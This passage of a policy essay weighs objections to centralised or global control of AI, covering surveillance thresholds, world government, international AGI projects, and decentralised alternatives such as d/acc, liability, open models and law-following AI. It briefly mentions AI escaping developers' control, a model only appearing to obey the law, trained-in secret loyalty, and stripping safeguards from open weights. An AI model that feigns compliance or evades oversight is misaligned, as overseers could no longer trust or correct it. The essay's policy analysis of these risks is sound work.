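These figures may now be out of date. Reason cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models have recently been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Faster research would probably also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, though METR did not measure that. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement in efficiency appears only in very large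 training runs. If so, people with a few chips have gained less than the average suggests.

The government could respond by continually raising the threshold so that it covered only the few largest projects. Whether this would be safe depends on the danger. Defenders against hacking might stay ahead by using newer, better models to repair software before criminals acquired the old ones. But a model that can help someone start a pandemic stays dangerous after a better one appears. To control that ability permanently, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would eventually cover universities, small companies and homes.

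Some supporters of a ban accept much of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods, since each improvement makes the limit on chips less effective. These measures would be much less intrusive than cameras around everyone's neck, but they would restrict scientific speech as well as hardware, much as the American encryption rules of the 1990s did.

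Bostrom argues that surveillance might also spread because a system that can watch everyone takes years to build, so a government that waits for a clear danger may start too late. He suggests that the government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but admits that this would make oppression more likely. Officials who had the system ready would also be tempted to use it against ordinary crime.

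A narrower scheme could still gain time, and Bostrom thinks even a short delay can help if protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones. An objector who took the risk seriously might therefore accept five years of inspections at the largest data centres. The law would then expire unless Congress renewed it, and only Congress could extend it to smaller data centres. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, the ban would be permanent, and the official who enforced the rules on advanced AI would also set the threshold.

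## The case against a world authority over technology

A ban on dangerous AI in one country does not stop a developer in another. Some people who fear a catastrophe therefore want an authority that could enforce limits everywhere, like the global body Bostrom considers. Many objectors, including some who would tolerate a national licensing agency, think this would be the most dangerous form of state control.

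People who live under a bad government can sometimes leave. They can also see that other countries do better, which gives them a reason to demand change. If the government becomes murderous, a foreign army may end its rule, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945. If one government ruled the whole world, its people would have no other country to flee to or compare it with, and there would be no foreign army to remove it.

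In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people could not escape the policies a world government made for everyone, even if it opened the borders between its provinces. Somin dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, mainly because he thinks moving gives people more say than voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas people who move abroad choose their government and have good reason to learn about it first.

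He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the risk of dictatorship is 63 percent. The essay mistakenly gives 37 percent, which is the chance that democracy survives (0.99¹⁰⁰). Ten separate democracies with the same yearly risk would do no better on average, since about six would fall. But if they fell independently, the chance of losing all ten would be only about 1 percent, so people would almost certainly still have a free country to flee to.

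### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war without creating a world state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a federation of free states, which Thorpe, in *Kant on the ‘Guarantee of Perpetual Peace’*, regards as the origin of the ideal of the United Nations. Kant thought separate states were better than one power that absorbed the rest, even though they might fight. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

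Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two reasons in Kant's work to expect a world state to go wrong. One is that all rulers are tempted to treat the public's will as their own, and only a public that argues about the laws can restrain them. People argue about laws that affect their lives, but they would find it hard to stay interested in general rules drafted for the whole world by distant officials. Better technology could help those officials govern such a large territory, but it would not make people care about the rules.

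The other reason is competition. Kant believed that the danger of war moderated despotism, because a ruler needs wealth to be strong, and merchants and manufacturers produce little wealth without some freedom. A world ruler would have no rival to fear and so less reason to allow that freedom. Even in a world of many states, AI might weaken this restraint by making rulers less dependent on their citizens.

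Pauline Kleingeld, however, thinks Kant opposed only a world state created by force, and Arthur Ripstein sees the passage as an attack on colonialism. If they are right, Kant gives little support for opposing an AI authority that governments joined voluntarily. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and judged them by how they governed afterwards.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

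The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion from twentieth-century history. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the worst regimes did not last longer and whether future ones could. He focuses on governments that tried to control nearly every part of life, not on ordinary dictatorships, which have often been durable.

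Nazi Germany lost a war that Hitler need not have started. In the Soviet Union and China, the decisive change came when Stalin and Mao died, still in power. Their power had been most secure when millions of people were starving. Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Much later, Gorbachev's moderate reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan concludes that these systems could have continued, but ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them.

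The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see how much richer and happier people were elsewhere. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as Albania did and North Korea still does. But it then learns nothing from other countries and falls behind them, until a stronger neighbour can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this choice the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would not face it, because it could let science and the economy stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

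Technology could help a totalitarian regime survive by solving the problem of succession. For Caplan, the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and life-extending drugs might mean the dictator never needed a successor. He doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, because the later Soviet leaders kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

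Caplan does not list AI among these technologies, but it could serve the same purpose by searching officials' messages for signs of doubt, or by replacing officials with systems that would not become reformers after seeing a richer country. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could preserve an institution's goals almost indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and checked against the original.

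Caplan also estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
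| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He says these figures are guesses, but they show how much his worry depends on political unification. If the only possible outcomes were that the world kept all its countries or merged into one, his figures would imply roughly a 20 percent chance of a merger. They also imply a 75 percent chance that even a single world state would avoid lasting totalitarianism.

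The estimates provide a rough test for a world AI authority. Suppose creating one raised the risk of permanent tyranny from 0.1 to 25 percent, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. The authority would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could accept that trade-off. Caplan would not, because he thinks most such dangers are small. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that of all the risks in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that he doubted AI threatened his readers' lives more than air travel did.

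He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, so his dispute with supporters of a world authority is largely about how dangerous AI is. He also told readers not to lose sleep over his own scenario. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, also ranks it below the most urgent risks, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then make its dominance last.

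### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has turned a similar warning into a religious theory of history. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and later gave them in Rome and, in September 2026, in Nashville. With Sam Wolfe, he wrote two essays for the religious magazine First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) and *The Pope and the Antichrist* (July 2026).

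The political part of Thiel's argument does not depend on the Bible. He argues that people would accept a world state only out of fear of something worse, such as nuclear weapons, climate change or AI. Controlling these threats would take power away from cities and nations, and he said in a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution that a worldwide ban on AI would mean watching "every keystroke everywhere". Taxes would probably rise too, because nobody could move away to avoid them. Thiel says people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but more about world government, because hardly anyone does. He also thinks halting technology would be dangerous in itself. If the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and politics would become nastier and more authoritarian.

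In Thiel's theology, this world state, or its ruler, is the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from one of Saint Paul's letters. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He sees early signs of the Antichrist's system in tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of bank payments. He considers America the best candidate for both the Antichrist and the power that holds the Antichrist back.

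The political claim has already had one good test. In 1946, when the atomic bomb was new and a film called *One World or None* was warning audiences about it, the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. Fear was intense, but neither side would trust its security to a body that the other might control. Fear has done much more to enlarge existing governments. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which Thiel blames for some of the financial surveillance he dislikes, six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

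Thiel's critics most often point to his interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* and Causeur's *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres* add that Palantir is building the surveillance tools a world state would need. This does not refute Thiel's argument but exposes a gap in it, because someone who fears global tyranny should worry about the companies that sell surveillance as well as the campaigners who ask for regulation.

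Lichtenberg's other criticism applies only to the theology. If people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, even without knowing it, nobody can sensibly discuss whether a particular rule is good. Caplan's version of the warning allows that discussion, because he admits that some dangers might justify the risk.

Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a world tyrant would want to stop technology that could make him stronger. Caplan's chapter suggests that a ruler without rivals has little to gain from progress and might lose control because of it. But such a ruler could also ban most research while still improving surveillance.

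Religious critics doubt that Thiel has the theology right. David Gibson of Fordham University thinks he misreads Pope Benedict XVI, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*. The verse about "peace and safety" is usually read as a warning against complacency, because it describes people who feel safe just before disaster. That reading supports those who warn about AI at least as well as it supports Thiel. He also refuses to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist, which leaves open what anyone should do if AI is as dangerous as the campaigners say.

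### Rule by experts

A world authority might govern badly even if nobody in it wanted to be a tyrant. This is the objection to technocracy, meaning rule by experts who are not directly answerable to the people they govern.

The classic source for this case is *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott argued that officials can manage only what they can measure, so they simplify the world to make it measurable. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least 5 million people into planned villages, often far from the fields they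 knew how to farm, and food production fell.

Scott thought such schemes became disasters when confident planners had the power to impose them and the public was too weak to resist. He valued the practical knowledge that people gain from local experience, which resembles Hayek's dispersed knowledge. But he was not a libertarian, and he warned that large corporations simplify the world much as states do.

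If a world authority forbade chatbots to diagnose illnesses, the rule might be sensible in Zurich, where patients can see a doctor the same day, but deadly in a village whose nearest doctor is two days away. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. She found that their rules usually fitted local conditions and that most of the people affected could help to change them (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*). Local knowledge matters much less for some other rules, such as a ban on instructions for making a pandemic virus, which are as dangerous in the village as in Zurich. Scott's argument is therefore stronger against an authority with broad powers than against one that deals only with a few extreme dangers.

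National experts are not elected either, but elected politicians can abolish their agencies, as Congress did with the Civil Aeronautics Board. Politicians in many countries would have to agree to abolish a world agency. Voters would also find it hard to judge its work. Somin points out that many Americans cannot name the three branches of their government, and doubts that they would follow policy for Africa or China.

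A single worldwide rule also spreads any mistake in it to every country. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. Japan was already advising people to avoid crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and it could do so because the WHO had no power to overrule it. But letting countries set their own rules can also lead to deaths. Frances Kelsey, an American official, refused to approve the drug thalidomide, while dozens of other countries allowed it and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. If Kelsey had decided for the whole world, most of those children would have been spared. A world regulator makes everyone depend on one judgement, and nobody can know beforehand whether that judgement will be right.

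### Washington's refusal

The American government rejects even weak forms of global AI governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress would come from free citizens and independent nations, not from bureaucrats.

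The United States has kept to this position since. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi the same month.

The panel can only publish reports, and the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. Neither can inspect a data centre or stop a training run, so the case against a world government hardly applies to them. The administration also does not oppose all international control. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The government also promotes American chips and models abroad as a package. If most countries came to depend on them, that one government could have great influence over the world's AI without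 any treaty.

### Treaties without a world government

Supporters of international rules reply that governments have long controlled dangerous technologies without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in more than 180 countries, but it has no army and cannot arrest anyone. If it finds a violation, it reports the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Inspections are one reason the number stayed low, and American protection also persuaded some allies not to build their own weapons.

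Somin accepts much of this reply. In his Cato Institute essay, he praises the World Trade Organization and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. He argues that a few large powers can often solve a global problem by themselves, because each knows that the agreement will collapse if it cheats. That could work for frontier AI while only a few countries can build it. If training becomes much cheaper, more governments will have to agree, and fewer of them will believe that the agreement depends on their own compliance.

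Objectors worry that a modest agency will grow. Caplan describes how environmental policy could lead to this. Governments would sign one broad treaty instead of many narrow ones, put economic pressure on those that refuse, and set up an agency whose decisions affect every industry. His main example of gradual unification is the European Union, which began as a set of economic agreements. But Britain left the European Union in 2020, and the atomic agency has not come close to governing anyone in nearly 70 years. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks people assume that global threats need global governance largely because the phrases match, and that they overstate the benefits of working together and understate the drawbacks.

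A treaty that countries can leave is safer for freedom, but its limits are easier to escape. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The world has survived that failure, but people who think a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone believe it would not survive one in AI. They therefore want an agreement nobody can leave, which would be more dangerous for freedom.

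### If the first AGI project ruled by default

Forethought doubts in *AGI and World Government* that the world can choose not to have a world government, although the debate so far assumes it can. Whoever first builds AGI must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The project could then choose whether to share its power. People who had successfully opposed every international authority might end up governed by one they had no part in designing.

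Caplan considered this possibility in a footnote and thought it very unlikely, because news of a breakthrough would spread before its owner could reorganise world politics. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, but a lead in AI might last longer if AI did the research.

Forethought tentatively proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI together under a temporary arrangement. If one member's government became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought does not want to include every country as an equal. It doubts that the United States would agree, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good system. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, 31 percent did.

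Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and members would vote in proportion to their shares. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it, and countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

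| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Forethought fixes each country's votes because AGI might make rapid population growth possible, perhaps through digital citizens, and a country could otherwise gain a majority by increasing its population. It admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed.

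The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all shares voted, the United States and the other founders together would have 67 percent, which is just enough. But companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent available to buy, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could amend the treaty by itself. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of six of the nine founders, which would prevent this. The voting clause in the draft treaty omits that requirement.

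The temporary arrangement is meant to end five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. No replacement could get two-thirds of the votes without the United States, and the draft does not specify what happens if the members fail to agree. If the old arrangement continued, the United States would have a strong reason to delay agreement, because it holds most of the votes.

Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, about three years later than planned, and capped any member's vote at 40 percent. But the United States needed the other members because an international call requires a ground station at both ends, and after AGI it might no longer need other countries' cooperation.

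Forethought would give the other founders some physical power as well. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the model would be encrypted and split among the founders, and each founder could shut the data centres down. Forethought concedes that the US government might refuse to let foreigners switch off American computers, and suggests that each founder could instead control only its own. In that case the others could destroy their half, but the American half would keep running.

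Time limits on power have failed before when the people in charge had no need to respect them. According to the Roman historian Livy, Rome gave ten men supreme power in 451 BC to write its laws, and a second board, appointed the next year, refused to step down when its term ended. It gave way only after the soldiers and common people walked out of the city. A board with an automated army could ignore such a walkout because it would not need the soldiers.

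## What objectors propose instead of central control

Most objectors would rather keep power over AI spread out from the start than give it to one body and hope that body later gives it up. They still have to answer the argument from catastrophic risk, so one test of their proposals is whether they could stop AI from killing millions of people, through misuse or because a system had escaped its developers. The other is whether they could stop a president, general or chief executive from using AI to seize power.

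### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin intends d/acc to pass both tests. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Mountains helped Switzerland survive while it left most decisions to its cantons. Similarly, quickly available vaccines would give governments less reason to restrict people during a pandemic, and secure computers would give the police less reason to spy on everyone to catch hackers. Buterin distinguishes four kinds of defence.

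| Kind | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, towns that can supply themselves |
| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters, virus tests on sewage, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and loss of privacy | Secure chips in phones, proofs of citizenship that don't reveal a name |
| Information | Falsehoods, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Fact-checks that users from both political sides approve, prediction markets |

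These proposals depend on defence keeping pace with attack. For hacking, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. In the simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw they find, so the attacker gets in only through one that the defender missed. The chance of this is

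1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

If *p* is 10 percent, the attacker gets in 61 percent of the time. If AI raises *p* to 50 percent for both sides, the attacker gets in 94 percent of the time, but if AI raises it to 99 percent, the attacker's success rate drops to 9 percent. AI could therefore make hacking much more common before making it rare.

Britain has seen some of both. In October 2026 ministers reported that government teams had used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A monitoring service had also cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Then a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually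 do about AI risks?*

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. In the August 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht points out that giving defenders early access to a hacking model lets them repair their software before criminals get the model. Even 30 months of early access to a model that designs pathogens would help much less, because nobody could develop and stockpile 100,000 vaccines. Buterin's air filters are a partial answer, since they can remove a virus that nobody has identified. But people would have to install them in most of the world's schools, offices and trains before the virus appeared.

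Buterin has suggested that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. That may be true of conventional war, but good cybersecurity does not protect people from smallpox. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that there is no single offence-defence balance.

Buterin found the criticism about time most compelling. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that d/acc would be much easier with half a century to prepare than with three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence. He therefore suggested an emergency brake, which would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed their permission every week.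 The same permission would cover every chip, so officials could not switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. However, any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's AI, and governments would have to force chipmakers to build in the switch.

Other critics think Buterin is too cautious. In April 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic and helped start effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. They discussed whether AI progress can or should be steered and how open source affects who benefits, according to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin shares the accelerationists' dislike of delay, but his 2025 essay warned that spreading power without strengthening defence creates a constant risk of disaster and a chance for someone to take permanent control as the public's protector.

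### Resilience

Some researchers who are not libertarians also want to put defence first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that keeping AI away from dangerous people will be enough. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better off whether its computers fail because of an AI agent, an ordinary criminal or a power cut.

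People can support resilience without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which gives it an advantage over most AI policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that drastic controls designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet. Spending on backup systems would not be wasted in either case.

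But Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. They mean this partly as reassurance, since slow adoption delays AI's effects on society, but it also delays defence. A hospital needs a budget, a contract and weeks of training to replace its old software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released. Resilience also doesn't help against extinction. It could make a seizure of power somewhat harder if it included measures such as paper ballots and courts that can keep working during an emergency.

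### Liability and compulsory insurance

Libertarian-leaning economists often like liability because developers don't need an official's permission in advance. But under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make a system safe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that developers of dangerous systems pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts would also add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse, since they could not collect anything after a real catastrophe.

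Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that its developer could pay for, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which the developer could not pay for. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer take that risk into account, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1 percent chance of happening. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be a good candidate for such extra damages, because it revealed a danger much greater than the harm it did.

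The method stops working for the largest risks. For extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion as before, the extra damages would be $8 trillion, about four times what Anthropic was worth in November. Weil would also make developers buy insurance, so they could not escape their debts by going bankrupt. Competing insurers would inspect models and charge careless developers more, so several companies would share the job of judging risk. But legislators would still have to decide how much cover to require, and if no insurer would sell that much, the requirement would amount to a ban. American insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations in the 1950s, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957.

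Buterin supports liability, especially for users, because it would encourage people to choose AI that stays under their control. He admits that it would not cover the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. It would also do little to prevent a coup, because someone who expects to control the courts has no reason to fear a lawsuit.

### A right to compute

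In April 2025 Montana passed a law protecting people's right to own and use computing resources. The state may restrict lawful private use, such as running a large model at home, only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

Laws like this are useful against careless or excessive rules, but they offer little protection against the governments objectors most fear. Federal law overrides state law, so a Montanan who kept a model banned by the Sanders and Casar bill could still go to prison. The Montana law isn't designed to prevent a catastrophe, although a court would probably regard stopping a pandemic as a compelling reason for a restriction. The law also protects a dominant company's data centre as much as a hobbyist's computer.

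### Open models and a research commons

Open-weight models offer more practical protection, because officials cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a president monopolised the newest AI, journalists and opposition parties would still have older open models. That would make it harder to stage a coup that relied on exclusive access to AI, but the models would be of little use against a robot army. People who use open models also depend on somebody to keep publishing new ones, and if publication stopped, their copies would fall further and further behind.

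Konwinski wants a research commons to keep open AI close to the frontier. Universities, governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute money and computing power, and scientists could do advanced work without joining a secretive company. He compares this with the internet, whose open standards let people build new services without asking a telephone company. Outside researchers would also find safety faults that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose.

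He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, though he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards new methods. The commons might therefore be unable to compete with the leading developers, but it could still check what they say about their models. It would need several independent funders, because a government that paid for most of the computing power could decide who used it.

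Open models do worst on the first test. Companies control dangerous models by training them to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers, which detect and block such requests. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht notes that the administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable model because officials thought its classifiers were good enough. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove these protections. Leicht thinks supporters of open models had good timing in the summer of 2026, because closed models had caused the visible accidents and the main worry was hacking, where wide access also helps defenders. He doubts that governments will stay tolerant once open models can help design bioweapons. He thinks it would be more honest for supporters to say that such models may end the nation state as it has existed for the last 70 years.

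### Shares for the whole world

Although Bostrom is best known in this debate for considering worldwide surveillance, he has also suggested a much less centralised way to build AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving the work to one or more companies and encouraging people in every country to buy their shares. The host government would regulate these companies and strengthen the rules on how they are run. Foreigners who owned part of an AGI company would have less reason to race or sabotage it. The plan also uses existing company law, which would help if there were no time to negotiate a treaty.

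Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how far wide ownership could fall short of shared control. If everyone on Earth had owned an equal part of the company in November, each person's stake would have been worth about $250. In practice, people with more money buy more shares, and Anthropic's founders can outvote the public shareholders on most matters anyway.

Bostrom's stronger corporate rules might correct this, but only if the host government enforced them. That government could also seize the company, and millions of small shareholders abroad could not prevent it. The plan would reduce one cause of catastrophe, the fear of losing a race to another country, but the extra investment could bring dangerous systems sooner.

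### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another proposal accepts that governments will use AI widely and tries to make the AI itself a check on them. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues give a general version in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever they worked for, and want developers to design agents that obey the law even when told to break it. This would matter most in government. American law, for example, forbids the president to ask the tax authority to audit a particular person. A frightened official might comply with such a request to keep their job, but a law-following agent would have no job to lose and would refuse.

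The proposal protects people from a ruler who breaks the law, but much less from one who controls the legislature, because oppression can be legal. Apartheid South Africa required black people to carry passes, and a system that followed the law perfectly would have enforced this more thoroughly than the police did.

Another objection is that the check gives power to whoever trains the AI. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that national-security AI shifts power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers. A court can read a lawyer's memorandum and reject its reasoning, but would find it much harder to review a choice engineers made through thousands of training examples. Lawfare adds that the important policy decision becomes how an agency configures its AI. Officials largely make that decision when they buy the system, often without public notice or congressional debate. In the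 worst case, the head of an AI project could train a model to refuse everyone's unlawful orders except their own, a form of the secret loyalty Forethought describes.

The proposal survives this objection because somebody has to train the AI anyway, and a model trained to obey every order gives its commander even more power. But the training needs checks too. Developers could publish the rules they train a model to follow, and outside testers could look for exceptions. Agencies could buy from several developers, so a conspirator would have to corrupt more than one. Congress would probably also have to protect suppliers, since the D.C. Circuit has ruled that training a model to refuse can justify treating its developer as a supply-chain risk.

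On the first test, such an agent would refuse to help a terrorist make a virus, as long as the terrorist could not retrain it. It offers less protection against AI that escapes human control, because a system might only appear to have learned to obey the law.

### Supervising companies like banks

Dean Ball, who criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, accepts a larger role for the state than most libertarians would. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. Bank examiners work in a similar way, checking whether a bank manages its risks properly and has enough capital to survive its losses rather than approving each loan. At an AI company, regulators could look at how well it protects its models from theft, what it does with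 them before release, and whether employees can report a danger.

This approach would cover testing accidents like those of July 2026. It could also apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research, which would leave out hobbyists and small companies. This threshold would not become outdated as training became more efficient, but it would miss a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

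Supervisors can also be too slow. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential. If AI supervisors did the same, an official could privately threaten an AI company with a bad report unless its chatbot became more polite about the president. Maria Vullo allegedly put pressure on Lloyd's while she was supervising insurers. Ball's approach does not cover the government's own use of AI, so it would restrain a reckless chief executive much better than a reckless government.

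### Dividing the state's power

In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that objectors can keep the state out of AI at all. He argues that modern states have kept their monopoly on force by taking over each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. AI threatens that monopoly because models as dangerous as today's best will eventually run on ordinary people's computers. Companies can tell officials only that a safeguard will probably hold, or will hold for a while. Neither intelligence agencies nor politicians who expect to be blamed for an attack will accept that answer.

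He also thinks the state has the means to take control. The printing press spread because governments were too weak to stop it, and encryption escaped control because it was hard to pin down. But AI depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill. The government needs the leading companies for its strategic advantage and for the stock market, so each side has reasons to accept the other's demands. Once in control, the state could keep its lead by using the best AI to monitor chips and watch for competitors.

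Leicht expects this to begin with informal requests rather than a new law, and it arguably has. In the summer of 2026, Trump kept Fable off the market until Anthropic had satisfied officials. OpenAI then accepted a delay to GPT-5.6 without protest, although the legal basis was unclear, according to Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab*. But if training becomes much cheaper, the state will lose some of the control it gets from large data centres. A prediction like this can also discourage people from resisting measures they could still defeat, as Anthropic partly succeeded in doing in California.

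Leicht accepts some state control because he thinks the security risks are real, but he would divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and third parties. For example, the NSA could test a model's hacking abilities, a civilian agency could decide whether to delay its release, Congress could set the standard for that decision, and outside auditors could report to both. A president who wanted to hold back a model because it had criticised him would then need help from people outside the White House.

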